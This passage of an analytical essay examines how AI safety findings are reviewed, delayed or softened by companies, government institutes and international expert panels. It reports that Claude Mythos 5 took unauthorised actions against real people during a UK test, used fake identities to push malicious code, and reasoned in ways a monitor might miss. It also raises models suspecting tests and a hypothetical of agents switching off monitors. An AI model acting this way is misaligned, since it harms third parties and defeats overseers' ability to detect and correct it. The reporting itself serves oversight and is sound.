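The agreement should list every ground on which the company may remove something, and define each one narrowly. Anthropic's definition of a privacy harm is a good example because it excludes "unflattering aggregate findings", such as a cluster showing that many users want advice on how to cheat on their partners. "Confidential information" should also be defined narrowly, because almost everything a company gives researchers is confidential until they publish it. The same list should apply when the company reviews proposals and decides which data to hand over. Otherwise the company can use a ground such as legal risk at these earlier stages, where fewer people will notice.

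The company's review needs a deadline, after which the researchers may publish even if the company has not replied. Anthropic gave its partners about 60 days to analyse the data and share their first write-ups, but mentions no limit on its own review. Facebook hoped the first papers from the Meta study would come out in mid-2021 at the earliest, but they came out two years later. Wagner thought the delay had made Meta less likely to change its platforms in response before the 2024 election. Meta's review was probably not the main cause, since the team had a lot to analyse, but a company could deliberately cause a similar delay by answering slowly.

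The contract should give the company no say over conclusions. Nyhan and colleagues had this protection, and it seems to have worked. The company should be able to comment on accuracy but not require changes. If the authors reject a comment, the company can publish its objection beside the paper so readers can judge both. The contract should also bar the company from announcing its own interpretation before the paper is out. Stroud and Tucker got Meta to wait by objecting vigorously, but less prominent academics might have failed.

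Researchers also need a right to disclose disputes, including refused requests for data. The public knows about the network data only because Wagner had access to the project and permission to write about it. Few studies will have an observer who can spend 500 hours on them, so researchers must be able to report disputes themselves. A similar right let METR publish the redaction statement in its November assessment of Anthropic. If the Stanford paper had included such a statement, readers would know whether the missing conversations were about misuse in general or only about ways around the safeguards.

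Finally, the parties should publish the agreement itself. Facebook's contract was on the website of Social Science One, the group that helped set up the project, so anyone could compare the company's promises with its legal rights. Anthropic has published a description of its agreements, but the exact wording would show whether the researchers could refuse the corrections it requested.

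## Government clearance of safety findings

Government testing institutes depend on developers for access and promise them confidentiality, much as academics and nonprofits do. But the institutes' scientists also answer to ministers or political appointees, and some of what they study could help someone build a weapon. A government finding may therefore go through confidentiality, policy and security reviews before publication.

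Two institutes do most of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, DSIT. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Until 2025 both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names.

### Security, policy and confidentiality

Suppose government scientists had produced the invented monitor finding. A security reviewer would look for classified or dangerous information. The reviewer might cut the exact commands the model used but would have no reason to remove the 23% figure. In the United States, only certain officials can classify new information. An author who is cleared to see it can challenge the decision within the agency and then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A 2009 executive order also forbids officials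 from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. Much dangerous information isn't classified, though, so an author who objects to cutting it usually has to argue the case with whoever is worried about it.

Press officers, senior officials and sometimes a minister's advisers carry out the policy review. They check whether a text contradicts government policy or comes at a bad moment, such as the week a minister announces that civil servants will use the model. Some of this review is reasonable, because readers may take a government scientist's recommendation for an official position. But policy reviewers have the most obvious motive to soften a finding, and they can object to it without claiming that publication would harm anyone.

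A 2008 Commerce Department order gives scientists at NIST some protection by barring officials from approving or rejecting research publications because of their implications for policy, budgets or management. The order doesn't cover a text that discusses policy, so a scientist who adds a policy recommendation to a safety finding could lose the protection. It also does little when an official never replies to a request for clearance.

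In the confidentiality review, the developer may read the draft, and the agency's lawyers check it against the agency's promises. The author can argue that a fact was already public or that the agency discovered it independently. The 35% figure would again be the hard case, because it comes from the company's reasoning logs. American officials have a personal reason to be cautious, since a federal employee who improperly discloses a company's trade secrets can go to prison.

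### What the institutes publish

In early 2024 the UK AI Security Institute said it would publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and security-related information, and would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. The institute now describes its blog as sharing "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates". Some findings may therefore remain unpublished, and readers have no list of them.

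The institute sometimes publishes findings on dangerous subjects. On 26 October 2026 it published a study of whether AI coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information. It has also published alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, on three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

CAISI publishes less about individual American models. Its research blog covers subjects such as how models cheat on tests, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which people attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses. In late 2024, CAISI, under its old name, and the British institute jointly published detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

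In September 2025, CAISI published one of its harshest reports on a named developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them, and the findings suited an administration that wanted customers to choose American AI. The findings may well be correct, but we can't infer from them whether CAISI would publish an equally harsh report on an American company that had lent it an unreleased model.

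The agreements with American developers are mainly about access. NIST (2024) announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would provide major new models before and after release, and that the institute planned to give the companies feedback. The announcement included no promise of a public report on each model. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to provide models with few or no guardrails, and describes the 2024 terms as similar. Testing a model without guardrails lets the government see the worst the model can do, which is also the kind of finding a security reviewer is most likely to cut.

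### Can developers influence what the institutes publish?

Developers grant all this access voluntarily, so the institutes face the same pressure as METR to stay on good terms with them. Critics gained an example in 2026. On 4 August the British institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people during a test. In September Anthropic released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

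The order of events looks bad but doesn't prove retaliation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident and was reviewing its security testing more broadly. A company worried about another accident might have made the same decision. Whatever the reason, officials elsewhere will have noticed that the UK lost access after the disclosure.

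The British institute's best answer is the work it has published since. In October it released results on eight models, including Mythos 5.1. It had run them with their cyber safeguards off and read their full reasoning, neither of which ordinary customers can do. So although Anthropic had skipped the test before release, it had not cut off the institute's access. The results also reflected badly on more than one company. In simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%.

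This is decent evidence that the institute doesn't withhold bad results to keep its access. But we can't tell from it what else the institute found, and results published after a launch come too late to affect the decision to launch.

### The red-teaming report that NIST never published

In October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia, in an exercise that NIST helped organise. WIRED reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and had exposed weaknesses in NIST's guidance on AI risks. A report on the exercise was finished around the end of the Biden administration, but NIST did not publish it.

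One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report "was never published", adds that it was January 2025, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions".

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that several of WIRED's sources said NIST had withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

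If the sources are right, officials guessed what their next bosses would dislike and acted on that guess without needing an order from the new administration. They may have guessed wrong, since the AI plan that the administration published in July 2025 called for the same kind of testing. But the plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, so the officials had some reason to be nervous.

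NIST's report on ways to break AI systems is the clearest known case of a government leaving an AI safety finding unpublished for political reasons, though the account of the motive rests on anonymous sources. Security is a weak explanation, because NIST could have removed any details useful to attackers and published the rest, including the weaknesses in its guidance. Other agencies and companies that were meant to use that guidance lost the chance to learn where it failed.

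### Changes to research agreements

In March 2025 WIRED reported on a new version of the agreement that NIST's outside research partners sign. According to EMEA Tribune's repost of the story, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners, and had added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped the development of tools for tracking where content comes from and labelling synthetic content.

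The reported changes were to the description of the joint work. People sometimes call them a ban on words, but they didn't require scientists to delete "AI safety" from a finished paper. They would affect research before a paper was finished, because a partner who wanted to study fairness now had less reason to expect NIST's help.

An elected government may change its research priorities, and bias in a model's political answers is a legitimate subject. Problems arise if those priorities determine what researchers conclude as well as what they study. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, at an agency that has long guarded its reputation for apolitical science. No before-and-after drafts have emerged to show that the directive changed a particular result.

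### Nuclear tests

The case for security review is strongest for nuclear weapons. Under American law, information about their design is secret from the moment it is created, even at a private company. An AI developer therefore can't simply test whether its model can explain how to build a nuclear bomb and publish the answers in a system card.

Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the company wrote that it does not publish the results of the agency's tests and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the agency. Anthropic may therefore know little more than its readers about which questions drew dangerous answers from the model.

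The company has been more open about safeguards. In 2025 it announced that a filter it had built with the agency could tell dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This figure is useful, but it measures how well the filter works, not how much the model could help a bomb-maker if there were no filter. Readers have to trust the government's judgment of that risk. The government could slightly reduce the need for trust without revealing any physics, for example by stating whether each new model did better than the last.

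### Two accounts of the July 2026 test

The British institute and Anthropic both investigated the Mythos 5 incident and published their results on 23 October 2026, which allows an unusual comparison. The institute's technical report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) briefly summarises it. Anthropic's account is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The table also draws on press reports that quote or compare these documents, mainly Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

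| Question | UK institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How often did it happen? | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, counting all seven models | Unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs |
| How serious was it? | "A serious incident" without real-world harm | "A severe form of dishonesty", about as serious as an earlier incident |
| What caused it? | Reasoning biased towards finishing the task, and the institute's own test settings | Weak operational security and problems with the model's alignment |
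| Why did newer models do better? | Perhaps better training, perhaps because they suspected a test | Better training may have contributed |

Both counts are accurate. The institute's August report gave 10 of 122 (8%), and 122 was a sensible denominator because the report covered every model the institute had tested. Anthropic's figure of 9 of 43 (21%) is more informative about Mythos 5, and less flattering to the company.

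Anthropic criticized the model's conduct at least as harshly as the institute did. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not seen a similar attempt to manipulate real people in its own tests or earlier incidents. The institute's wording on harm became more reassuring over time. In August it wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", and in October it wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Further investigation may have justified the stronger claim, but the October summary doesn't explain the change.

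Each organisation had something to defend. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off safeguards, and XenoSpectrum reports that some of the institute's instructions wrongly prohibited the route to the solution. The institute admitted in August that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The October report is deliberately limited to the model's alignment and refers readers to a separate post on the institute's security, so anyone who reads only the report will learn much more about the model's failings than the institute's.

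Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already given a broader explanation, covering this incident and three others that the company had disclosed. In October the company added that the protections in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Both statements could be true, since they concern different incidents and perhaps different protections, but the first is more reassuring without the second.

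The main disagreement is about the newer models. In the institute's simulated challenges, the rate of attempted delivery fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so the institute could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. In Anthropic's replays of the original run, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and three newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. An earlier Anthropic assessment, which eWeek describes, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80%. All three sets of results show improvement, but its size depends on the scenario.

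Järviniemi and colleagues are open about what they don't know. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as saying in August that it was not yet sure when the model "understood it was taking real world action". By October the institute thought the model had probably been reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and suspected that training had rewarded this. It called its evidence about training relatively indirect, because it lacked information about how Anthropic trains its models. The institute can't check this part of the explanation, which is the most important, without Anthropic's help.

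The two investigations were not fully separate, although Anthropic calls the institute's work an "independent report" and the institute says Anthropic did its analysis independently. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they worked closely with Anthropic, "with both groups sharing and discussing findings". A few researchers on each side could study the unredacted transcripts under agreed terms, while a larger group saw redacted versions.

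Neither organisation says, in describing this cooperation, whether it read the other's draft. Two reports that agree are weaker evidence if their authors discussed their findings first. The two organisations evidently still disagreed about newer models after their discussions, which is reassuring. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for another review. A sentence in each report stating who had read what before publication, and what changes they had requested, would have answered the question.

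### Research funded by defence agencies

Outside researchers can also need a government's approval if a defence agency funds them. A standard clause in American defence contracts bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written permission, which the contractor must request at least ten business days in advance. The clause doesn't apply if the contracting officer has confirmed in writing that the work is fundamental research. Since 1985, presidential policy has been that fundamental research should normally be unrestricted, and that the government should classify it if it needs to be secret.

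A university team should therefore settle whether the monitor study counts as fundamental research before it signs the agreement. If it does, the team can publish both figures without asking for approval. If it doesn't, an official can hold up the paper, and the university may lose its export-control exemption. If a professor doing fundamental research writes a paper with a defence company whose part of the project is restricted, the joint paper may also need approval.

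When a text needs approval, the Pentagon's review office may check it for both security and consistency with policy. If the office cuts a passage without explanation, the author can't tell which reason applied, and only security has much to do with protecting the public. The Pentagon's own principles forbid withholding information to protect the government from criticism or embarrassment, and the author can cite them in an appeal.

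### Forcing publication

Anyone can file a freedom of information request for a finding that a government body holds but won't publish. In the United States, the main exemptions closely match the three reviews. Agencies can withhold classified information, internal deliberations (including many drafts) and confidential commercial information. They are supposed to release factual material they can separate from the deliberations, so a request for the NIST report might at least produce the list of 139 attacks, unless the agency thought the list too dangerous to release.

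The commercial exemption is a bigger obstacle to releasing findings about a developer's model. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covers information a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality promise in an access agreement therefore also makes it easier for an agency to refuse later requests from the public. For some joint research with companies, the law lets an agency keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, including results it helped produce.

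Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to the AI Security Institute through its ministry, with exemptions for national security, commercial interests, information given in confidence and research that the authors still intend to publish. For several of these exemptions, officials must weigh secrecy against the public interest. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. The research exemption is sensible for a study that will come out next month, but an institute could abuse it by saying indefinitely that it plans to publish.

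Legislators can demand more information than the public can. A congressional committee can subpoena an agency's records and read classified material in private. A House of Commons committee can also demand papers, but in practice it has little power to make a minister provide them. As the UK Parliament's request to Anthropic showed, committees still have more influence over a public body than over a company, because legislators control the public body's budget and can question the responsible minister.

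Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within, have broad rights to their agency's records, including drafts and emails. They are well placed to find out why a report was never published, but they can't order its release. Their independence is also limited, since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, has been through such an inquiry before. In 2019 the government's weather agency, also part of the department, issued an unsigned statement criticising its own forecasters for contradicting President Trump about a hurricane. The department's inspector general investigated the department's role in the statement. She complained that officials were delaying her report by claiming that parts of it were privileged without telling her which parts. The report, published in 2020, criticised the department.

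## Expert reports written for governments

When a government commissions a safety report, its officials can delay it. If thirty governments commission a report together, there has to be a rule on whether each of them can do the same. Two international bodies that write about AI give no government this power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives it to every member government, and most of the evidence on how governments use it comes from the IPCC.

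These reports contain little new research, so softening would mostly affect which findings the authors select, how confidently they state them, and what they put in the summary, which few ministers read beyond.

| Step | International AI Safety Report | IPCC summary for policymakers | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing authors | The chair | Elected scientists, mostly from government nominations | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them |
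| Drafting | More than 30 independent writers | Scientists who wrote the full report | The 40 experts, with help from UN staff |
| Review | Outside experts, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Outside experts and governments | No detailed procedure published |
| Response to comments | The writers and chair decide | The authors revise, then negotiate with governments | The panel decides |
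| Approval | The chair | All governments, line by line | The panel itself |
| Disagreement | A footnote or appendix | A recorded objection, on request | A general disclaimer |

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. As chair, Bengio chooses the writers and has the final decision on the report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version". The UK government meant to review these rules before later reports, but no newer version seems to be public.

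The latest edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes its review process. Specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to use, incorporating them "where appropriate".

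The government nominees include officials as well as academics. In May 2024, some were from the US Commerce Department, Turkey's industry ministry and the UAE prime minister's office. Under the rules, the chair and the secretariat try to get the nominees to agree. If that fails, the chair decides, and a nominee who still objects can have the objection printed.

Ireland's nominee objected to the negative tone of the first interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The report didn't need everyone's approval, so Bengio could leave the text unchanged and let readers see the objection, rather than having to persuade the nominee or make the text more positive.

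The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no section for differing views, though the rules also allow these in footnotes. The nominees may have resolved any serious disagreements or preferred not to publish them.

### What the secretariat and companies can do

The British government provides much of the secretariat. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat members from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will keep this role until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for the report.

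The secretariat's work is mostly administrative, but it also collates the nominees' comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. Someone who condenses 200 comments into a two-page list has some influence over which ones the chair takes seriously. The writers may also cite the institute's own test results. There is no sign that British officials have softened anything, and the chair can overrule them. Moving the secretariat to a body that does no testing would still remove the awkward overlap between coordinating the report's edits and producing research it may cite.

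Eighteen industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 draft. They could comment on it but had no power to approve or reject it. About 30 civil society groups could also comment, although one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

The companies have more influence through the evidence they publish. A main finding of the 2026 edition is that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies ran or commissioned much of that testing, so the writers depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

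The writers also decide what to leave out. In 2026 they narrowed the report to risks that arise from the most advanced systems, dropping the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They told readers that other bodies, including the UN panel, assess these subjects. This division of labour is sensible, but someone who reads only this report could conclude that the omitted subjects matter less.

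Ministers can emphasize their own priorities in signed forewords without editing the science. In the forewords to the 2026 edition, the British minister praised AI's contribution to growth and the Indian minister stressed fair access to computing power and data. Readers can easily tell these statements from the experts' findings.

### Why the United States is missing

The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, but none from the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department, which the previous edition had named, gave no public explanation.

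The Americans may have disliked the content, or they may have been avoiding international commitments. The second explanation has some support, because a few days later the United States opposed the new UN panel on AI before the panel had written anything. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned against stifling technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The safety report isn't a UN project, though, so this objection may not explain the earlier refusal.

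Bengio could publish without American support. If every government had needed to approve the text, the United States could have demanded changes in return for its agreement, or blocked the report. But the United States commented before it withdrew, and those comments aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the writers accepted changes for a government that then refused to support the report.

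### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Governments have much more control at the IPCC. They agree on a report's outline, nominate many of its authors and comment on drafts. The authors then bring a short summary for policymakers to a meeting that usually lasts about a week. Delegates go through it sentence by sentence, and the chair moves on only when nobody objects.

Governments accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, as a whole rather than negotiating each line. The scientists also attend the meeting and can reject wording that contradicts the full report, which makes it hard for governments to insert false statements. Governments can still remove a true statement by refusing to agree to it.

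The best-known example is the summary on reducing emissions that governments approved in Berlin in April 2014. The authors' draft included figures that grouped countries by income. These showed that emissions had grown quickly in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several developing countries objected, and the final summary left out the figures and the accompanying text.

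The delegates were worried about negotiations for a new climate treaty, due to finish in Paris the following year. A 1992 treaty had given industrialised countries stronger obligations than the rest. Grouping countries by income could support an argument that some of the rest should now do more. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014), Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had worked on the report, argued that how countries are grouped has political consequences even if all the data are correct. A chart of each country's total emissions since 1850 would have been equally accurate and would have embarrassed different governments.

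This is a fair point about the choice of chart, but it doesn't justify leaving policymakers with no such comparison, because the summary could have shown the data grouped in two or three ways. The deleted figures remained in the longer technical summary and the full report, where specialists could find them.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described a second set of cuts in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He wrote that governments would approve his section only after deleting everything that made any one of them uncomfortable, which was almost 75% of the text. He thought "Summary by Policymakers" would be a more accurate title than "Summary for Policymakers". Stavins didn't accuse the delegates of bad faith, since their job was to represent their countries' interests. Many of them would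 also negotiate the treaty.

Berlin wasn't typical. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final versions. Summaries generally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. They shrank in the exceptional cases where a subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. In the one summary the researchers tracked through every stage of revision, the authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, largely to improve clarity and rigour. Changes at the meeting put more emphasis on policy relevance, examples and the nuances of expert judgement.

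Some members of the team had helped run one of the IPCC's working groups, so they had a reason to defend the process, but their counts are hard to dismiss. The counts don't establish how much softening occurs, because they measure length, and a summary that gains ten examples can still become less informative if it loses one figure. The study suggests that approval does the most damage when a finding helps one group of countries in a dispute with another, and that elsewhere government comments often improve the text.

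### What governments give in return

Defenders of the IPCC's method usually argue that approval commits governments to the findings. A delegate who has agreed to a sentence in front of nearly 200 countries can't easily dismiss it as propaganda later. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued similarly that the UN should produce regular scientific reports on AI with deep involvement from member states, because this can give the conclusions political legitimacy. It also accepted that broad participation makes reports slower and less clear, so it favoured several complementary reports over a single comprehensive one.

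The defence has had mixed results. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C, but the United States said its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the specific findings. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Approving the summary had not made them support the report, but it may have limited how they could object, since they fought mainly over a verb in a diplomatic text and did not reopen the summary.

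In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC altogether. Decades of line-by-line control had not kept it there.

### The UN panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a more formal link to governments than Bengio's safety report does, but governments have no right to edit the panel's text. Its mandate comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel must publish an annual summary of existing research, which must be relevant to policy but not recommend particular policies. It can also publish shorter briefs. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

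The Secretary-General chose 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants and put them to the Assembly as a single list. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but said the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest.

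No government approves what the panel writes. The resolution contains no approval step, and the United Nations' *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can give their views to the panel's co-chairs at meetings held up to twice a year, and they discuss the panel's annual report at a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

This independence was a compromise. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted more say in nominations and a way for governments to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any route for government influence. Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc in AI negotiations at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Everyone agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance,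 although four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American ones.

The governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so the panel had to write its own. In February, Britain urged the panel to decide how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish its decisions.

### What the panel's first report shows

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) had to be ready for the Dialogue in Geneva in early July, about four months after the panel first met on 3 March. In a press release, the UN promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

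The UN panel's report doesn't look as if nervous governments edited it. The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some have already broken them. It also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Governments deleted this kind of comparison between countries from the climate summary in 2014. If the UN panel had needed line-by-line approval, the United States, China or a country embarrassed by its own tiny share could have tried to remove the figures.

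Governments influenced the report most by setting its scope before the panel wrote it. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons and any military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The panel disclosed this gap but couldn't have filled it, even if all 40 experts had considered military AI the greatest danger.

Three employees of the United Nations University also supported the editing and drafting, and nine people from other UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The drafting staff answered to the panel on substance, which is a useful safeguard. However, the report describes a UN-based platform for discussions between AI developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". It may be a good idea, and the experts may have thought of it themselves, but readers cannot tell whether they did because the panel has not published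 drafts or a record of who proposed what.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving the amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of members' interests. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when they applied, so the UN should already have much of the information about members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

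They also object that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. Bengio's safety report has the same problem. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, at least two of the panel's other members were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Governments therefore shouldn't treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

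### Does more control buy more acceptance?

Governments have the most control over the text of IPCC reports and the least over Bengio's safety report, but their support doesn't consistently follow that order. China nominated an expert to advise on the safety report without getting a veto, and 117 countries voted for a UN panel whose findings they can't edit. The United States declined to support the safety report, voted against the UN panel and left the IPCC. Its position seems to depend much more on who is in office than on how much control it gets over the text.

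These are only three cases, and supporting a process is easier than accepting its conclusions. The 117 countries voted before they had seen any findings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 member states for the Geneva meeting, which the panel's report informed, but attendance doesn't show that they believed the report. A better test would be whether governments cite the report when it supports a policy they dislike, but it's too early to know whether they will.

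Government approval of a report probably helps most with governments that are willing to take part but worry about how others will use the findings. They can object, and they learn about the evidence in the process. Approval does little for a government that rejects the whole exercise, and it lets that government obstruct everyone else.

The drawbacks are clearer. Reports can lose findings that matter in a dispute between countries, as happened in Berlin. For AI, these might include which countries' companies have the weakest safeguards, or how much of the risk comes from models that anyone can download. The process is also slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double 10 to 18 times in six years, so the summary would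 describe systems that nobody used any more.

A voting rule could reduce the delay. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of governments that could amend the experts' wording and would approve the final report, in both cases by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* gives the council 40 members, so 27 governments could rewrite a sentence, although no single government could block one. If most governments disliked a finding, this might be worse than the IPCC's method, unless the experts could refuse any amendment that contradicted their evidence. The UN didn't adopt the idea.

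For AI reports, the better arrangement is probably to let governments comment and to publish their objections, but to leave the wording to the scientists. Governments that want a negotiated statement can write one under their own names after the report is published.

### Softening by consensus

Scientists who need to agree with one another can soften a report's findings even when governments have no control over the text. Suppose 40 experts discuss the invented monitor finding. Thirty think AI agents often switch off monitors in ordinary use, and ten think this is rare. All 40 can accept the sentence "AI agents may switch off monitors in some circumstances," but the ten doubters can't sign the stronger claim. If everyone has to agree, the group tends to settle on the weaker sentence, and readers never learn that three quarters of the experts think the behavior is common.

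The same pressure weakens reassuring claims, since the thirty wouldn't sign "this is rare" either. Consensus therefore often makes a report less informative, but not always less alarming.

In climate science, for example, the IPCC projected in 2001 that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 its range for the 2090s was 18 to 59 centimetres. The new range left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because the authors had no agreed way to estimate them, so a casual reader would have wrongly thought the worst case had improved. The authors disclosed the omission and warned that larger rises were possible, but the 59-centimetre figure became much better known than the warning. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC should give more attention to such uncertainties, even where experts can't agree on a figure. In 2013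 the panel included an estimate of these ice changes, and the top of its range for 2100 was 98 centimetres.

*Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) suggests a broader cause. Scientists value restraint and don't want to look alarmist, so even without pressure from lawyers or ministers, they may demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. AI researchers may be less prone to this, since some of the most prominent ones warn publicly about catastrophe, but a panel that includes both those researchers and their critics still has to agree on wording that everyone can accept.

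The UN panel described its report as "a broad consensus", wrote that no member is expected to endorse every point, and said members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". This is honest, but readers can't tell from it which points members disputed or how many disagreed. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it smoothed over the differences. The report usefully lists seven areas where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions, but weak evidence is a different problem from disagreement among experts. A minister might respond to the first by paying for research and to the second by asking each side what would change its mind.

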